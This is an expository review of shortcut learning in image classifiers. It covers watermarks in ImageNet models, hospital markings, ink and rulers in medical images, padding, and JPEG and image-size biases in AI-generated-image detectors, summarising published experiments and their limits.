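Chinese watermarks produced clearly higher AUC values than watermarks of Latin letters, Hindi or numerals. The classes most responsive to those three were classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is expected. Chinese characters affected classes that have no connection to text, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, an early and influential convolutional network, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. Scores for some classes fell when the watermark appeared. The researchers found no comparable effect for the other scripts.

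The AUC shows that a watermark shifts a class's score by a lot compared with the normal variation between pictures, but the class may still be far from being the top prediction, so this result should not be read as 285 separate shortcuts. The network's outputs also share the same internal features. If training on cartons produces a feature that detects Chinese characters, that feature can have a positive or negative weight in other classes' scores, even if few of their own training pictures are watermarked. A negative weight would explain the classes whose scores are higher when the watermark is absent. For "broom" and "apron", it is also plausible that their own training pictures contain watermarks, since online wholesalers sell those products too. Counting the watermarks in each class's training pictures would help to decide between the two explanations.

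The comparison between scripts is also weakened by the watermarks all having the same font size, because seven Chinese characters then cover more of a picture than seven Latin letters or digits. The larger area may explain some of the difference, but it less easily explains why the most responsive classes changed from text-related objects to household goods.

### Inheritance and a simple repair

Developers often reuse an ImageNet network for a new task by keeping its internal features fixed and training a new last layer. The new model can then inherit features that detect watermarks. Bykov and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which this sensitivity persisted after fine-tuning on other datasets. They also replaced the last layer of DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, to classify images into the 256 object classes of Caltech-256. Some of the new outputs were highly sensitive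 to Chinese characters.

DenseNet-161 turns each picture into about 2,200 numbers, called features. To make a new model less sensitive to Chinese watermarks, the researchers ranked the features by their sensitivity d to these watermarks, dropped a share from the top and trained the last layer on the rest. Dropping 0.5% of the features, or about 11, already reduced the new model's sensitivity considerably. Dropping up to 10%, or about 220, reduced it further with no significant loss of accuracy on Caltech-256.

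The method takes little work and needs no watermarked training pictures, since anyone can add text to ordinary ones, but the developer must know which artifact to look for. The evidence comes from one network and one new task, and the researchers used the same kind of artificial watermark to choose the features and to judge the result. Small responses to the watermark across many of the remaining features could still add up.

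### When every class has its own watermark

In ImageNet, the watermark is useful for only part of one class. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) show in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* what can happen when a mark identifies every class. They wanted to help people publish photographs without letting others train a useful classifier on them. They assigned each class a number and blended it into all the training pictures of that class, half transparent, as in ImageNet-W. They picked the digits at random from a collection of handwritten ones, so the number 263 looked different on each picture of a corgi and the network could not simply memorise a fixed pattern of pixels.

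On pictures without numbers, the networks' best accuracy fell from above 70% to below 40% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from above 50% to below 30% on ImageNet. The objects and their correct labels were unchanged, so the drop came from the missing numbers.

Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that even their unprotected models had low accuracy for these datasets, and they tried only one set of training options on ImageNet. The conditions were also extreme, because every training picture had a mark that gave away its class, which left no unmarked examples to encourage the network to learn the object. The carton class has both marked and unmarked pictures, which may be why ResNet-50 could still recognise about half of the unmarked cartons.

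### A wider search of ImageNet

Watermarks are a small part of what ImageNet classifiers learn by accident. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes for spurious features, which can trigger a class when its object is absent. They split each class's score into contributions from independent patterns of variation among its training pictures. For each class, a person then looked at ten of these patterns and the training pictures that showed them most strongly. This took about 45 seconds per class and revealed 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

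Their main examples, such as graffiti on freight cars and eucalyptus leaves around koalas, are part of the photographed scene, so they are shortcuts but not artifact shortcuts. The closest example to a watermark is a printed label that triggers "hard disc", but it is also part of the scene. The method may be poorly suited to marks like the carton watermark, because the person accepted a feature only if they saw that the relevant area was mostly outside the object, and the Chinese characters lie on top of the object.

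The results are still useful here because they show how few contaminated training pictures are enough to create a shortcut. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Four networks classified photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", including a photograph with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The photographs were unedited, so an unnatural overlay cannot have caused the errors.

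Neuhaus and colleagues also built a test from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each that show the feature but not the object. They measured how well a model's score for the class separated these photographs from genuine pictures of the object, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged 0.850. The same design scored 0.917 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, some of which, such as "bird feeder", are the misleading features. Models pretrained on billions of web pictures scored no higher. As with ImageNet-W, more pretraining data reduced the reliance on these features but did not remove it.

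The researchers' repair, SpuFix, requires no retraining. It subtracts a misleading pattern's contribution to the class's score whenever that contribution is positive. On the network they used for the search, SpuFix raised the average from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain was much smaller for stronger models, and was only 0.009 for the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet.

### Newer encoders

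The models in the ImageNet-W comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so their figures should not be applied directly to the encoders of 2025 and 2026, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-W with three encoders that remain in wide use: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. But it changes the test by overlaying class names and measuring how well various methods erase the trace of the text from the encoder's output. Its results therefore cannot show whether SigLIP or DINOv2 associates Chinese characters with cartons.

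Judging by the older results, current encoders are probably less sensitive than ResNet-50 but not free of the problem. SigLIP learns from captioned web pictures, as CLIP does, so it may show a similar weak association. DINOv2 has no captions from which to learn the word "carton", but a classifier built on it may still learn the shortcut, since the encoder only has to represent the characters clearly for a later layer to use them. The ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3 also learned its features without labels, and it had a carton gap of 44 points once its last layer was trained on ImageNet.

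Developers can check this with code released by Li and colleagues, which adds the watermark as images load. Repeating the test with English text would serve as a control. A large carton gap with Chinese characters and a small one with English would point to the shortcut, while similar losses of accuracy with both would suggest that overlaid text in general disrupts the model's classifications.

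## Text, rulers and ink in medical images

Hospital staff add marks to medical images for good reasons. A radiographer puts a metal "L" or "R" beside the patient before taking an X-ray, so nobody later confuses left and right. Some systems print text in a corner, such as a note that the scanner was portable. Dermatologists draw around a mole in ink before removing it, or photograph it next to a ruler.

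These marks can predict the diagnosis even though none of them is a symptom. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so one hospital's style of metal letter can correlate with disease. Clinicians also choose what to mark. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a "theoretical risk" that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions. The ink would then record an expert's opinion, and a classifier could score well just by detecting the ink.

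### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labeling criteria were also looser at Mount Sinai, where an image was labeled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility.

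The researchers trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on held-out images.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

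The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Most of the difference comes from recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Zech and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.861 for ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the X-rays.

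The two networks trained at a single hospital system did about as well at Indiana as in their own systems, which is a better result than people sometimes suggest. The network trained on both systems had the highest score at Indiana. Pooling the data may therefore have helped there too, although it made the internal score far too optimistic. However, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

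To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
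| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The strongest evidence in the study comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the correlation between hospital and disease. When the two were uncorrelated, the model's performance on the Indiana images matched its internal performance. Making the hospital predictive of the disease raised the internal score and lowered the Indiana score.

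The evidence on the metal letters is weaker. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Its heatmaps were especially bright on the letters and in the corners, but the letters weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner and processing differences could explain that. Nobody removed the letters and measured the change in the pneumonia score, so the experiments show that the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, but not that this information came from the letters.

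Images from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable images taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the text and inverted colours only when they looked through the images afterwards.

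### COVID-19 and the swapped letters

In 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the detectors could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their second took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 images in the positive collection and 96,270 in the negative one.

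Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, they scored between 0.70 and 0.76, about half as far above the chance level of 0.5. Simpler models did no better. Relabelling the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive didn't close the gap either, so the datasets' different definitions of the disease don't fully explain it.

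Saliency maps, also called relevance maps, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, the letters "L" and "R", arrows and other annotations. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce counterfactual images by altering negative X-rays to look as if they came from the positive collection, and vice versa. The GAN changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed letters and annotations and changed the borders.

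The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned these altered images to the new class, which shows that they relied on something the GAN had changed. But the GAN had changed both the lungs and the letters, so the result cannot show how much the detectors relied on each.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and left the rest of each image unchanged. The network outputs log odds for each image, which are converted here to probabilities.

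| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative image given the positive image's letter | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Positive image given the negative image's letter | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letter did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The letter therefore affected the prediction well beyond the disturbance that any pasted patch causes. Still, the positive image stayed firmly positive with the wrong letter, and the negative image stayed negative with moved shoulders. The figures come from individual examples, so they do not show how often a letter would reverse a diagnosis.

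DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but the edits alone don't establish it, because it depends on how much of the remaining external performance came from cues such as the patient's sex or position. The practical harm was probably small. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent".

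### X-rays without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the middle of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, so networks had to rely mainly on the margins. The networks could still tell any two of four public collections apart, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.999. Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs hidden, and took the negative test images from a collection not used in training. The AUROCs were now between 0.36 and 0.68. The networks had been able to identify an image's source from its margins, but this helped little in detecting COVID-19 when the negative images came from a new source.

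*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* found that removing the lungs from the images barely changed the accuracy of its COVID-19 network. In some cases, the network did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent and most thorough of these experiments in *Mask of Truth*, using 93,203 images from PadChest, which also supplied the negative Spanish images above. They trained networks to detect five conditions, using whole images, images with the lungs cut out and images of the lungs alone. Because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the lungs' outline, they repeated the test with a rectangular hole.

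Even with the rectangular hole, networks had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. Age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam gave only 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks used information in the margins beyond these basic facts. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

One objection is that disease can be visible outside the lungs, since fluid may collect at their edges and an enlarged heart lies between them. Sourget and colleagues therefore showed images to a radiology resident with five years' experience, who found only two of 35 cases in the images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart still in view. This result makes it unlikely that the networks relied mainly on ordinary medical signs, though the test was small and the resident found even some whole images hard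 to judge.

The networks trained on images without the lungs then did poorly on NIH images, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on whole images. The cues they had learned from the margins of the Spanish images were mostly specific to that collection.

Studies that crop images to the lungs are harder to interpret, because accuracy can drop when a model loses either a shortcut or useful medical context. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that cropping made networks slightly worse on patients from British hospitals, and suggests that they had lost annotations they were using as shortcuts. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also found that tight masks reduced performance, but suggests that they removed useful medical context. Two of the models in the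 British study improved marginally on international data after cropping, which is weak evidence that the missing annotations were shortcuts useful only locally.

Classifiers do not always work once the relevant area is removed. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc. The AUROC was 0.58 with the disc removed, 0.44 with a rectangle around it removed, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. A further test found that the networks responded to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so a network can rely on the wrong feature even when it uses the right part of the image.

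### Ink, rulers and coloured patches on skin

Researchers have produced images of the same mole with and without a mark, either by photographing it both ways or by editing the image. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The images were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. The marks were made with gentian violet, a common surgical ink.

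| Images | Benign moles correctly classified | Melanomas found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 22 of 23 |
| With ink | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 23 of 23 |

Ink reduced the network's specificity, the share of benign moles it classifies correctly, by 38 percentage points, so 41 more people with a harmless mole would have received a false alarm. The moles were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the change. The network did even better on cropped images than on clean ones, so something else in the background evidently mattered too, and comparing inked images with cropped ones would exaggerate the effect of ink.

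The experiment shows that ink changes the prediction, but not why. The direction of the change fits a network that had learned to associate ink with melanoma, though a neutral mark of another colour would have been a useful control. Ink raised the scores but mostly preserved their ranking, with AUROC falling only from 0.969 to 0.922. A higher threshold would therefore have prevented many of the false alarms if every image had been inked. In a clinic, where some doctors use ink and others don't, no single threshold would suit both inked and unmarked images. The simplest remedy is to avoid skin markings in training images, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) recommends.

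Winkler's group repeated the experiment with rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to images of 130 lesions, again 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Physician's Weekly identifies the network they tested as Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product trained on more than 150,000 images. Four of the six bars significantly reduced specificity, from 87.9% to 43.9% or less. With the worst bar, the network classified every benign mole as a melanoma. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas found, did not change significantly.

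The effects of the six bars differed widely, which suggests that the network responded to particular designs rather than associating all rulers with cancer. Those designs may have accompanied melanomas in the training images, or they may have been rare or absent there. Only a count of the rulers in those images could show which explanation is right.

The coloured patches in the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images, lead to the opposite and more dangerous error, in which a cancer is classified as benign. The patches are round or oval stickers beside the mole. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained a standard network on data in which patches appear only with benign lesions. They then pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions and digitally removed them from pictures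 of benign ones. Adding patches made the network misclassify significantly more cancers as benign. The case for a learned shortcut is stronger here than for ink or rulers, because the correlation in the training data is known and the edits moved the predictions in the direction it implies. Other researchers have used the same patches to test training methods that penalise a network for relying on them.

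### Calipers in ultrasound

A sonographer who measures something on an ultrasound image places small crosses, called calipers, at its two ends. The scanner often saves them in the picture, along with text such as the name of the body part. Calipers are unusually informative artifacts because they show that someone found the structure worth measuring and where its edges are.

The clearest evidence concerns segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure instead of naming a class. Sourget and colleagues cite *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) as finding that calipers can serve as a shortcut and affect how accurately a network draws the outline. A network can find the boundary by locating the caliper crosses. Calipers would help a classifier only if sonographers measured one class more often than another, as they might with suspicious lumps.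 The segmentation result makes such a shortcut plausible in classifiers but doesn't demonstrate it.

### When performance holds at a new hospital

Some networks still perform well on images from new hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell slightly from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 on NIH images to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The NIH figures differ because each comparison uses only the findings that both sites share.) The transformer followed the same pattern. Five radiologists provided the Hanoi labels, which were probably more accurate than the NIH labels that software had extracted from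 written reports.

These results are evidence against the idea that chest X-ray networks work only at the hospital where they were trained. But the AUROC measures how well a network ranks patients within one hospital, so it stays the same if every score there rises or falls together. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold can change. With the thresholds set at NIH, the convolutional network's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked those patients well. A learned response to the hospital or differences between the patients could cause such a shift, and the study does not separate the two.

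The heatmaps were not useful for detecting these errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. On NIH images, this measure was no better than chance at separating the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones. It helped somewhat on images from Hanoi, but even there the network's confidence was a better guide.

A shortcut can also keep working at a new hospital because both hospitals share the practice behind it. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The drain is in the patient, so it is not an artifact in the sense used here, but it has the same effect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found that excluding images with drains lowered performance on both NIH and Stanford data. A network that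 relies on drains could pass an external test and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues raise the same concern about the direction of the X-ray beam, which their networks could also recognise at new hospitals.

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained for one task. Medical foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of scans and then adapt to many tasks, may behave differently. Sourget and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the robustness of transformers and vision-language models to shortcuts had been studied only on natural images. They also cite a comparison in which networks pretrained on medical scans relied less on shortcuts than networks pretrained on ImageNet, although both performed about equally well on ordinary tests. Medical pretraining may help, but the final training on labelled images can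 still introduce a shortcut, as it can in classifiers built on general encoders. The test used on networks in 2020, which swaps the letters between two X-rays and uses random patches as a control, would be just as easy to run on a foundation model.

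## Borders, padding, image size and file format

Some artifacts come from the software that prepares images for a model or saves them to disk, unlike the letters on X-rays and the ink on skin, which were already in the images when someone collected them.

### The padding around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their horse detector with a neural network that accepts only square images, so they padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph gains 32 rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. Even after the central crop, about 15% of the network's input is padding.

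Padding an image by repeating its top and bottom rows of pixels produces vertical stripes wherever the colour changes along those rows. A street scene therefore gets striped bands above and below it, while an aeroplane in a clear sky gets plain blue ones. During fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC, the network learned to treat these plain bands as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had introduced the artifact themselves by padding images of every class as a routine step.

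Researchers had inspected the relevance maps of all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. They found this only when software sorted the maps into groups and one small group of aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges. The padding was a secondary cue, because the network usually recognised aeroplanes by the aeroplanes themselves.

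To test the cue, the researchers made the pictures square in five other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score. All five lowered the score on aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour or cropping did. This result alone is ambiguous, because the network had been fine-tuned only on pictures padded with repeated border pixels, so any other padding was unfamiliar to it.

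The pictures without aeroplanes are more informative. Sky-blue padding raised their "aeroplane" scores, while noise, mirrored edges and cropping lowered them. Unfamiliarity wouldn't explain why scores rose for the one class whose training pictures often had blue padding. Plain padding also had more effect at the top and bottom of the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures than at the sides of the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which matches the relevance maps.

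This is partly a context shortcut, because the sky is part of the photographed scene. The padding strengthened it by stretching a thin edge of sky into a wide, featureless band. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky could cause many false detections, though they didn't test this.

Padding every picture with the same grey would remove the sky colour, but the bars would still reveal whether the original was landscape or portrait. Cropping avoids the bars but loses part of the picture.

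### Frames and dark corners

Some pictures already have a frame when they enter a dataset. In ImageNet, some photographs of mountain bikes have a grey border, and some pictures of stoles (long shawls) have rounded corners. Skin images often have dark corners because the round opening of a dermoscope doesn't fill the rectangular picture. The size of the dark area depends on the instrument and the zoom, so a classifier can infer the clinic from the corners.

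Cropping removes only thin borders. A common way to prepare ImageNet test images is to scale the shorter side to 256 pixels and keep the central 224, which cuts 16 pixels from each end of that side. A border thicker than about 6% of the shorter side would remain partly visible.

A network doesn't necessarily use a frame just because it appears in images of one class. To check, a researcher can easily adapt the aeroplane test by adding the frame to pictures of other classes and seeing whether the "mountain bike" score rises. A frame of a different colour would serve as a control.

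### How JPEG leaves a signal

File formats leave subtler marks. A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and divides each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For every block it computes 64 coefficients, which state how much of each of 64 fixed wave patterns the block contains. It then divides each coefficient c by a step size q and rounds the result, which is called quantisation:

stored value = round(c / q)

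restored coefficient = q · round(c / q)

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 decodes to 32, and a coefficient of 7 decodes to 0. With a step of 10, the 37 decodes to 40. The file's header contains a table of the step sizes, and lower quality settings use larger steps.

Quantisation removes fine detail and leaves the restored coefficients clustered at multiples of the step. Because the encoder rounds each block separately, small jumps in brightness can also appear along the block edges, in an eight-pixel grid. Forensic methods use these traces to find edited photographs. For example, *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* (Mandala, 2026) recompresses a picture at seven quality settings and measures how much it changes each time.

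PNG, by contrast, stores pixel values exactly. Saving a JPEG picture as a PNG therefore changes the file type but preserves the traces.

### Real photographs in JPEG, generated images in PNG

File format and image size matter most for detectors of AI-generated images, which have to rely on faint traces because the pictures often look real. Developers usually train these detectors on JPEG photographs of many sizes from the web and on generated images saved as PNG files in the generator's fixed output size. A detector can then separate the classes by format or size. Stojnić and colleagues found that general-purpose encoders also retain information about compression and cameras, so building a detector on one doesn't prevent this.

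In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in GenImage, a benchmark that pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. Most of the photographs are JPEG files of quality 96, with sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels. The generated images are uncompressed squares of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels, depending on the generator.

The researchers first compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, ResNet-50 detectors classified many more of them as real, and average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9%, close to chance. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces that had been stored as PNG files and contained no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of the uncompressed faces as real,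 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, so compression itself made this detector more likely to classify an image as real.

Image size also had an effect, even though the network first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A picture shrunk from 450 pixels has different traces from one shrunk from 256. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated images they had been trained on. For example, the detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN did well on most photographs except very small ones.

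Grommelt and colleagues then built a matched training set. They kept only photographs of quality 96 with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each ImageNet class. This matching was possible only for the three generators with 512-pixel output and reduced the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives average accuracy over the test images of all eight generators.

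| Network | Original training data | Matched training data | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% | 11.1 |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 74.1% | 85.8% | 11.7 |

The gain is striking given how much data they discarded, but it reflects more than format. Matching only the compression made detectors more robust to JPEG but improved their accuracy on other generators only slightly. Most of the 11-point gain therefore seems to come from matching size, perhaps helped by the balanced classes and a new cropping procedure. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, which also outputs 512-pixel images, probably because their earlier success had depended partly on the shared size.

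Randomly compressing the training images is a common alternative, but it doesn't fully equalise the classes. The photographs end up compressed twice and the generated images once, and the second compression leaves its own traces.

### Telling a bias from a loss of accuracy

A fall in accuracy after compression can mean that a detector uses compression as a cue or that compression has hidden the evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, distinguish the two using the detector's score, the estimated probability that an image is AI-generated. They subtract the original image's score from the altered image's score and average these shifts separately for real and generated images. If compression merely hides evidence, scores for real images rise and scores for generated images fall, so the two averages roughly cancel. If the detector is biased, both move in the same direction,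 or one moves much further than the other. Their overall measure, which runs from 0 to 2, takes the absolute value of the sum of the two averages at each quality level, then averages over the levels.

They checked the measure on three detectors trained on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images.

| JPEG compression in training | Shift, real images | Shift, generated images | Overall |
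| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real images only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

Compressing the other class instead reversed the direction of the shift, which clearly demonstrates that the classifier had learned a format shortcut.

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors and found that each was biased under at least one alteration. Compression pushed the scores of two, AIDE and SPAI, strongly towards "real". But on one dataset AIDE's accuracy rose as compression increased, so an ordinary robustness test would have made it look good. The cause is less certain here than in the controlled experiment, because both detectors use fine detail, which JPEG removes, and nobody retrained them on matched data.

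### Making the two classes alike

Recent work tries to avoid the problem by generating a counterpart for each real photograph. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* describes one such method, in which developers pass the photograph through an autoencoder, the part of many image generators that compresses a picture into a short code and then decodes it. The copy has the same content and size as the original, so a detector has to look for traces of the decoder. However, copies from a single autoencoder cover only some of the traces that other generators leave, according to the same paper. Matching the pixels may also leave differences in fine detail. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) cites earlier work that had to align the images' frequencies too.

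In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) trained a detector on 5,000 photographs and copies of them passed through an autoencoder, without any generated images. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 87.5% of the generated images in GenImage, compared with 85.3% for a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. All test images were saved as JPEG files of the same quality, so file format couldn't explain the result.

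However, the autoencoder slightly smoothed the copies, which introduced a new artifact, so Pandey added blurred photographs labelled "real" to the training set. Without them, the false alarm rate on mildly blurred photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%. Shrinking images to three-quarters of their size and saving them at JPEG quality 75 reduced the share of fakes the finished detector caught by 22.5 percentage points.

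The method used to match image sizes can change which detector scores higher. In the Synthbuster benchmark, the real photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide and have to be made smaller to match the generated images. The new detector led the older one by 4.4 points when Pandey shrank the photographs, but trailed it by 9.7 points when Pandey cropped them. Neither method is neutral, because shrinking and cropping give the photographs different levels of fine detail.

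Synthbuster has a format problem too. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) chose it, reasoning that good results there cannot come from JPEG traces. Ricker and colleagues excluded its Adobe Firefly images because they had turned out to be JPEGs saved as PNGs. Pandey included them, and they were the new detector's best case, with a lead of 56 points over the older one. Without Firefly, the new detector's average for shrunken photographs would go from about 4 points ahead to about 2 points behind. The detector may not have responded to the hidden compression, but including those images makes the comparison less reliable.

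Some studies still train on mismatched formats and check afterwards whether the mismatch affected the results. The main experiments in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) use JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. In a further test, the researchers retrained their detector entirely on PNG files, and it still performed well. This makes it unlikely that the detector depends on the file type, although PNG photographs can carry traces of earlier compression.

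### Predicting the label without the picture

Developers could catch many of these problems before training an image model by training a simple classifier to predict the label from each file's width, height, type, compression settings and size in bytes, then testing it on held-out files. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the label is predictable without looking at the picture.

Pandey found that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon, a benchmark of images collected from the web, were exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images was. Mandala found a similar difference in file format in CASIA v2.0, a collection of authentic and edited photographs, where 60% of the edited pictures and none of the authentic ones are TIFF files.

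| Dataset | Information used | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon | Width | 1.000 |
| Chameleon | Ratio of width to height | 0.887 |
| Chameleon | File type and JPEG table | 0.535 |
| CASIA v2.0 | Whether the file is a TIFF | 0.798 |
| CASIA v2.0 | Width, height, their ratio and file size | 0.919 |

Compression settings can reveal an image's class even when every file is a JPEG. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 real and generated faces, and the best had an AUROC of 0.996. After a reviewer asked about compression, they examined 250 files per class and found that all the real faces shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another. The header alone was therefore enough to separate the classes in those files. The detectors' results on 80 screenshots were compatible with chance. The screenshots were a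 new kind of image and also lacked the compression difference, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

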